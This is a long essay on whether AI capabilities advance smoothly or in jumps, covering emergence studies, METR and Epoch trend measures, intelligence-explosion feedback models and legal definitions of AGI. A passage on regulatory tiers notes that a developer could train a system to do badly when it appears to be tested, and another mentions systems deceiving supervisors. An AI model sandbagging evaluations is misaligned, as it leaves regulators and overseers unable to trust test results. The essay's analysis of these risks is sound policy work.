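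The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this by asking models to keep a running total of numbers attached to a list of words, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below half. Models made more mistakes when the text they were given included their earlier ones, and larger models had the same problem.

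DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps in a single turn, while R1, a version trained to reason before answering, managed over 100. This gain looks more like a jump than any that came from making models bigger, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from larger versions of V3. But part of the gap exists because V3 had to answer without writing out its working.

### Jumps that better scoring did not remove

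Later studies found some sudden changes that remain when researchers give partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by loss instead of size. On four of their twelve tests, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability that the models gave to the right answer. Past that point, however, scores climbed gradually. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) similarly found that models of most sizes had about the same loss when they learned to resume a sequence they had seen earlier.

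Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. The best-known example is grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then learns to solve new ones after much more training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt learning in small language models called Pythia. They used ten copies of each size, each with different random starting values, and tested whether each copy could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a copy gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. This jump happened at different times in different copies, and it never happened in some of the smallest.

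Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version saved just before it, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that something changes abruptly inside the model. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and each of the main tests used a single example.

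*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. The researchers trained hundreds of small models at each size to add long numbers, again varying the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add the longer numbers and those that had not, even when scored on a continuous scale. As models got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose fairly gradually. A developer who trains only one model at each size sees either a failure or a success, and may mistake the first success for a threshold.

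The researchers did find one abrupt change. Single-layer models failed on the longer numbers at every width tested, and very successful models suddenly appeared at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. In another experiment, with multiple-choice exam questions, failing models mostly hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A sudden rise in an exam score can therefore come from learning the answer format. That might explain part of the threshold Du and colleagues found on exam questions, but not the one on word problems.

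Researchers still disagree about whether capabilities jump or grow smoothly. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives sudden success on long answers from smooth improvement on single tokens and treats emergence as predictable. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), treats it as inherently unpredictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

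Rules tied to specific dangers should therefore require testing every model, including repeatedly during training. A larger model may succeed where a smaller one failed, and two models that a company trains in the same way may end up with different skills. The same experiments give much less support to a threshold at AGI. They test narrow skills, such as copying a sequence or adding numbers, which models learn at different times. General ability could consist of thousands of such skills, each learned abruptly, and still rise smoothly.

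### What the overall trends measure

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It uses a statistical model to estimate how capable each AI system is and how hard each benchmark is, so Epoch can compare systems that never took the same tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculates that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Growth has stayed close to that rate since, so progress sped up without a single large jump.

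Time horizons are easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures them, using over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people METR times are more like new hires than experienced employees.

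Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR found that exponential growth fitted those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. After adding more tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger one, before the correction.

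In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had explained in its February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. When an agent succeeds at nearly all the tasks, too few failures remain to show where its chance of success drops to one half. The estimate then depends on a few long tasks and the shape of the fitted curve. With its current tasks, METR could hardly distinguish a system that can do month-long projects from one with a 20-hour horizon.

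The two measures are good evidence that AI did not make a sudden general leap between GPT-4 and the point at which METR's tasks ran out, but much weaker evidence about whether AI has changed, or will change, in kind. An index of test scores could rise at its usual rate while something it doesn't measure changed abruptly, such as a system's ability to learn a new job from experience or to deceive the people supervising it.

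Averages also hide differences between fields. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people disagreed about whether o3 was a step change because they had different kinds of work in mind. They expect AI to become useful enough to automate most tasks at very different times in different occupations.

### How often other technologies jumped

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the history of technology as a starting point for estimating how likely one is in AI. They began with around ninety suggested examples, according to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports results for 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at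 the previous rate. If something had been growing by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events that clearly put a trend at least a century ahead. Of the 38 trends it examined, 12 contained at least one such jump, and the average rate was about 0.1 per cent per trend per year. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so even this jump depends on what one measures.

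The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is at best an upper limit for technology in general. They also had to judge how each trend would have continued. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating towards a limit in the 1860s.

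AI Impacts examined two trends in AI, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition around 2012, and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in either. But ten years is a high threshold. At the recent pace, it would mean a gain of at least 140 points on Epoch's index, more than three times the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A two-year jump would be too small for AI Impacts to count, but it could still leave a regulator with rules written for much weaker systems.

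The first non-stop transatlantic flight may be a better guide to AI than the overall count. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but none could fly far enough to affect the transatlantic speed record. In 1919 one crossed non-stop at about four times the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner. Grace thinks intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump, and that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it.

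Reliability could limit what AI agents can do, as range limited where aeroplanes could fly. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. That speed is little use on a month-long project if the agent always makes a fatal mistake in the first week. Once agents became reliable enough to finish such projects, they might do them several times faster than people from the start, even without a jump in speed or reliability.

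### What would count as a jump

To show convincingly that a capability jumped, evaluators would have to address Schaeffer's objections. They would need to choose the test and the scoring before seeing the results, give partial credit, and ask enough questions to detect slight ability in weaker models. If scores with partial credit also jumped, the scoring could not be the cause. Evaluators would also need access to model versions that a company saved during training or never released, because a company that releases nothing for a year and then a much better model may have been improving steadily during that year.

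A leap to AGI would have to occur in unrelated fields at about the same time. A model that suddenly mastered hacking would justify urgent safeguards against hacking, but it would be poor evidence of a general threshold. A model would be much stronger evidence if it beat the previous best score on Epoch's index by 28 points, or about two years of recent progress, and improved in law and biology as well as in programming.

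Sarma and colleagues want governments to have monitoring that can detect jumps in capability as well as extrapolate trends. They think officials should reconsider longer forecasts if, for example, an AI system completes a software project of several weeks by itself. This would be a jump only if it happened much sooner than METR's trend implied. To tell the difference, evaluators will have to write a large set of projects that take people several weeks, and time people on them, before a system can do the work.

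## Whether AI research by AI creates a threshold

Even if AI improves smoothly while people do the research, progress could change abruptly once AI systems do most of it. This is the strongest version of the phase-transition comparison because it involves a quantity with a critical value. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the chain reaction depends on how many further atoms each splitting atom causes to split, on average. If that number is 0.99, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.01, the reaction grows until something stops it.

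### A loop with a critical value

In the simplest version of the argument, the quality of AI software, S, depends on all the research that anyone has ever put into it, C:

S = C^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles the quality of the software. If r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find so quickly that doubling the research less than doubles the quality.

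Software quality, S, here means efficiency, so software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to S. Since S equals C^r, where C is the total research done so far, C grows at a rate proportional to C^r.

S doubles each time C grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it lasts 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long.

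At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit within about 4.8 times the length of the first. Nobody expects infinitely good software, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the improvement. At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

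| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.3 years |

Values of 0.95 and 1.05 lie on opposite sides of the critical value, but with either one, the software becomes 32 times as good in about five years. Unlike water and steam, the two paths would be hard for an official to tell apart for the first few years, although they eventually separate completely.

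If r is below 1, the acceleration doesn't sustain itself, but progress could still be too fast for governments to keep up. Suppose that r is 0.7 and that automation suddenly gives a company ten times as much research effort, which makes its research ten times as fast. Software that had been doubling every year would now double in about five weeks. Each later doubling would take longer, but the company would still complete eight doublings in under three years instead of eight years.

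### Estimates of the returns to research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) brings together most of the evidence on whether r is above 1. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Chan and Winter's colleagues on the paper include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity.

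Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that automation might give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. To get this figure, they divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI has the computing power to generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens models used on runs of up to eight hours in one set of research tests. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and that the company would devote all that computing power to research.

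Their model of the loop replaces the simple model's r with two parameters. λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their r is λ divided by β, and its critical value is still 1. They take their figures from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with r being above or below 1.

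Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months of full automation. They use the averages of the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start. A λ above 1 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, which is surprising because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate each other's efforts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a standard growth model in which λ is at most 1 for this reason. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, but it shows that the speed depends on more than whether r exceeds 1.

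The historical data could also overstate r. AI companies improved their software while adding enormous numbers of chips, and some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, work much better with a lot of computing power. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If some of the apparent gains from research came from the chips, r would be lower once a company had to rely on software alone. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and counting them would make r higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which could make their estimates of r too high or too low.

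An earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson put about a 60 per cent probability on an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent on it compressing more than ten. These probabilities are guesses informed by a model. Both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, and Eth and Davidson also worked on the September paper, so the three papers are not independent evidence.

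All these estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. To assess the present, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as connected feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose r is 1.4, but making models 1 per cent better raises total research effort by only 0.5 per cent, because people still do much of the work. The product is 0.7, which is too low for the loop to sustain an acceleration. At full automation, the elasticity of 0.5 would rise to 1, and the product would rise to 1.4.

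Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger. Two of the team, Cunningham and Whitfill, called their calibration "very loose" in a research note that METR (2026) published in July. They were least certain about how much improved models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, which matters most here. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

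### Chips, people and time

Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study this constraint in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues, summarising the limited data, write that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

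Suppose a new training method can be trusted only after a test at 1 per cent of the scale of the final run. If final runs become ten times larger, the same chips can run only a tenth as many tests, no matter how many AI researchers there are. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they help the tests and the final run equally. But researchers can already learn something from very small models, and the bottleneck will ease if they get better at it. Nobody yet knows how much better they can get, which seems to me the largest gap in the evidence.

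Work that AI can't do is another limit. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Davidson and others which finds that an explosion is possible in principle despite such tasks, if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. No one has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Training data could also run short, especially in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. In AI research, an agent can often change some code and see the result quickly.

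Ord thinks the usual equations leave out a more basic factor, the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a better model helps with research only after someone has designed, trained and deployed it, and the main training run alone can take three months or more. Ord proves that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough, however large the gains in each round.

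He illustrates this with a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling took at least a month, chip speed would never become infinite.

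Growth could still be very fast. Ord expects automation to shorten generation times until they reach some minimum. Growth might then become exponential, at a much faster rate than today's, before finally levelling off. If each round took a month and improved the software by 20 per cent, the software would become about nine times as good every year. Amodei's proposed waiting period would in effect set a legal minimum time for one such loop, in which companies use each new model to improve the next. It would have less effect on improvements to a model that companies are already using.

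Ord also points out that progress could level off well before any limit on intelligence itself, because chips, training data or the basic design of the starting system might hold it back. Even a loop above its critical value could therefore fade after a few doublings. Neither Ord nor Chan and colleagues claim to know where progress would level off.

### How much research AI already does

Some observers see AI's growing role in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others looking at the same AI companies see a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this disagreement in its report on an expert workshop it held in July 2025.

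The most dramatic figure since then comes from Anthropic, which reports that the share of its AI research and development that its systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if they are accurate, research would go only about 35 per cent faster if AI did its share instantly while people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed. The gain could be smaller if AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, or larger if AI lets people spend their time on better ideas.

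*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI doing more of the research doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained loop, which requires improvements from one round to make the next round more productive. Epoch's capabilities index has kept rising at roughly its earlier rate, which is mild evidence that no large acceleration has begun. But faster research can take months to show up in a released model, so the index might not yet reflect what Anthropic measured in August.

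OpenAI's claim is about the difficulty of the work AI does rather than the share. In September 2026 it reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the September paper. OpenAI calls this an "automated research intern" and says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This matters for the feedback loop because a million AI researchers that need regular help would require a great many human supervisors.

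In the same company's tests, GPT-6 also fails some research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days to complete. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, goes further in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, those results are stronger evidence against a coming explosion than the share of code is for one, because the loop needs better research, not just more code. But one company's tests are a narrow basis for concluding that the loop is weak.

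Chan and colleagues note that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety problem, and can sometimes predict more accurately which research ideas will work. They also cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they acknowledge that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

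*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a different result from a tougher test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models have come out since. Still, these researchers knew the questions well and had no commercial reason to find the agents' work impressive. If there is a bottleneck in AI-run research, it would be in turning competent engineering into worthwhile findings.

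METR has tried to measure progress on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contestants made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It also reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Contests like this are useful because they measure an actual improvement in training and outsiders can check the result. But they are much smaller than frontier research, so a winning method might not work on a large model.

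Nearly all the evidence that automation is advancing quickly comes from companies reporting on themselves, and those companies benefit when investors think they are close to automating research. Independent evidence is less impressive, but it covers few tasks and often older models. Chan and colleagues take the prospect very seriously but conclude, citing Cunningham's calculation, that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion needs.

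### Why this is not a threshold at AGI

The loop could pass its critical value before anyone builds AGI, because AI research might be one of the first kinds of work to be fully automated. Chan and colleagues give three reasons: the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do this research.

The systems doing the research might not become AGI quickly, either. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Ord argues that models like the one above describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because they count the AI researchers a company can run but leave out whether those researchers get smarter. He doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present methods work in fields where software can't easily check the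 quality of an answer.

AGI could also come first, since a system can match people on most tasks without being able to improve AI. Even if the system were a very good AI researcher, its developer might have too few chips to test its ideas, which would keep the loop below its critical value.

Laws written for AGI could therefore apply too late to prevent a research explosion, or apply to a system that would never cause one. Governments can avoid this mistake. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that the European Union's AI Act and an American national security memorandum already identify AI that builds AI as a concern. But people disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some say it has begun once AI helps at all with AI research, while others reserve the phrase for growth faster than exponential or for research without human help. A law that used the phrase without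 defining it could apply to every AI company today or to none.

Chan and colleagues would have companies report more specific measures, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency gains, and how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord would add generation times. A government could attach duties to any of these, but it couldn't simply wait for r to pass 1, because estimates of r are too uncertain and Ord shows that returns over a limited period can't be used to tell whether growth will eventually run away. If a company's models improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, officials would know that progress was accelerating but not whether it would keep accelerating.

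## Whether law can define AGI

A law that puts duties on developers of AGI needs a definition that officials can measure a system against before it does any harm, and that companies can't easily manipulate. The definition also has to track the danger that justifies the duties, or the law will burden harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Most people who have defined AGI were trying to set research goals or settle arguments about progress, so it's only a minor fault that their definitions work poorly for deciding when legal duties apply.

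Legislators can choose from many definitions of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, collects a sample of them. One, from ARC-AGI creator François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems it was neither designed nor trained for. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that the best-known definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about AI systems won't reconcile them. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against six approaches to defining AGI. Only the approach based on task performance supported it. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, but it is hard to dispute that the definitions measure different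 things.

### Effects, levels and profiles

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by its impact, so rules triggered by it could take effect too late. Officials could confirm that a system met the definition only after it had done a great deal of that work or been tested on a fair sample of the whole economy. Much valuable work is also physical, so a system that ran entirely on servers might never qualify, even if it were very good at designing weapons.

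*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. Its principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises them, include judging a system by its potential rather than its deployment, and describing a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an "Emerging" system as about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, the general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging.

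A legislature could attach heavier duties to each higher level, but it would first have to decide which tasks count and how to weigh them. If a model programs better than 99 per cent of programmers but plans projects worse than most managers, its level depends on how many of the listed tasks involve planning. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* divides AGI into weak, partial and full versions. These range from a system that performs tasks at an average human level to one that can do roughly all intellectual work at expert level without supervision, so a law that referred only to "AGI" could mean any of them.

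*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to quantify AGI. Its 33 authors include Bengio and Tallinn, who sat on the UN panel, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress. The paper defines AGI as a system whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 points, using a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human intelligence tests.

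| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition is much better than an argument about whether a chatbot "really" thinks, because it shows where a system is weak. GPT-5 could do mathematics well but could not learn something in one session and still know it in the next. An official could also apply the definition before a company released a system. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes the test harder to cheat on. But they expect different people to reach different total scores, and a company facing expensive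 legal duties would contest its score.

The total also depends on how one adds up the domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains pull the result down further. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. In the version of the scores he used, this lowers GPT-5 from 58 per cent to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. If a law set its trigger at 50 per cent, GPT-5 would be above it by the ordinary average and far below it by Fourati's method, although both use the same test results.

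Fourati's objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with an overall score of 90 per cent but no long-term memory would be badly impaired. But Fourati's figures are sensitive to a technical choice. A single zero would make some of these averages zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. At p = 0, where M becomes the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 16 per cent. If its memory score had been 1 per cent instead of zero, it would have scored nearly 40 per cent. A company could therefore greatly raise or lower its system's score by making a trivial change to the system's memory.

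The result also depends on which humans a system is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal with its own list of ten faculties, would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris used skilled adults. A system that drafts contracts better than most people but worse than most lawyers would pass the first comparison and fail the second. Burnell and colleagues would keep the test questions secret and have a third party audit the results, which a regulator would need. But they also report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and their examples of finished profiles are hypothetical.

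None of these scores tracks danger closely. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Their AGI score includes points for keeping a musical beat and reacting quickly to a sound. A system that could engineer a pandemic pathogen but couldn't keep a beat would therefore score below 100 per cent, and a law that applied only at the full score would not cover it.

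### Testing whether abilities last

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks Hendrycks and colleagues treat intelligence too much like a checklist. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster, which philosophers of science use to explain biological species. Members of a species share a cluster of properties, and mechanisms such as reproduction keep those properties together. The cluster is real even though its boundaries are fuzzy. Reynolds argues that general intelligence is similar, so a test should check for the mechanisms that keep abilities together as well as the abilities themselves.

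He would therefore retest a system after removing some of its tools, rephrasing the questions or waiting several days. He would measure whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses survived, how much of the testers' teaching it remembered after one, three and seven days without access to the earlier conversation, and whether it corrected its mistakes over repeated attempts. He combines the three measures into a stability score by taking the cube root of their product, so one bad result has a large effect. A system with 0.9 on two of the measures and 0.2 on memory would get about 0.55.

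Reynolds then sketches three tiers of regulation:

- Above 60 per cent for breadth and 0.75 for stability, developers would face quarterly assessments and have to publish reports on training data and design.
- Above 75 per cent and 0.85, with good retention after three days, they would also need independent safety audits and outside testing.
- Above 90 per cent and 0.9, with every part of the stability score above a human-based threshold, the system would count as general-purpose. Regulators could restrict its deployment and require tests of its alignment and its effects on society.

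He says that the numbers are only illustrative and that regulators would have to set real ones from data. With his sample weights for the ten domains, GPT-5 would score about 64 per cent for breadth, which is higher than its original score because he gives more weight to reasoning and knowledge and only 7 per cent to storing memories. Yet he criticises equal weights for giving memory too little importance. His stability test would still keep GPT-5 out of every tier, because it retained nothing between sessions.

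That may be the right answer for a philosopher asking whether GPT-5 has general intelligence, but it is worrying for a safety regulator. A system that retains nothing from one day to the next can still help someone break into a power station, yet it would face no duties under these tiers.

Reynolds's precautions against cheating have a related problem, which is that they don't stop companies from scoring low on purpose. He would draw the tests by lottery and reveal how he had chosen them only afterwards, so companies couldn't train for particular questions. This works when a company wants a high score to impress investors. But a company that wants to avoid regulation would prefer a low score, and it doesn't need to know the questions in advance to get one. A developer could leave out long-term memory, or train its system to do badly when it appears to be taking a test. Scoring systems with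 their tools removed would lower the scores further. A regulator should want to know the most a system can do with good tools, because criminals will use them.

### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, shows how much tools can matter. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the environments. When the test came out in March, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent or less.

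The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the day of the release. Each came from a different harness, the software that passes information to a model, manages its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

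Both numbers are accurate. The lower one allows a fair comparison between models, and the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with good support. Burnell and colleagues had recommended testing whole systems, tools included, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They acknowledged that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more suspicious, since they think workarounds such as long context windows and outside search can create an illusion of generality.

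A law that set its trigger at 80 per cent on this test would have to specify the harness. If it named the standard one, it would have missed what Astra could already do with a different one. If it counted the best harness available, a model could legally become AGI months after its release because an outsider had written a better harness for it. If the model were open-weight, its developer might not know this had happened. A statute that named a particular test would also become outdated quickly, since results on this one went from almost all failures to almost all successes in six months.

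### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried to make AGI a trigger in a binding agreement. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and by 2023 OpenAI said on its website that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. The board could therefore make a decision that denied OpenAI's largest investor access to later technology.

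The companies later added a financial test. According to press reports in December 2024, they had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This made some sense as a contract term, because profit is easier to estimate than general intelligence. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. A profit test would count a very profitable advertising system as AGI, while excluding a system that could do brilliant scientific work if its owner gave it away for free.

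A new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2025 made much less depend on a declaration of AGI. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include systems built after AGI.

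OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The main terms that once depended on a contested judgement about whether AGI had been reached now depend on dates.

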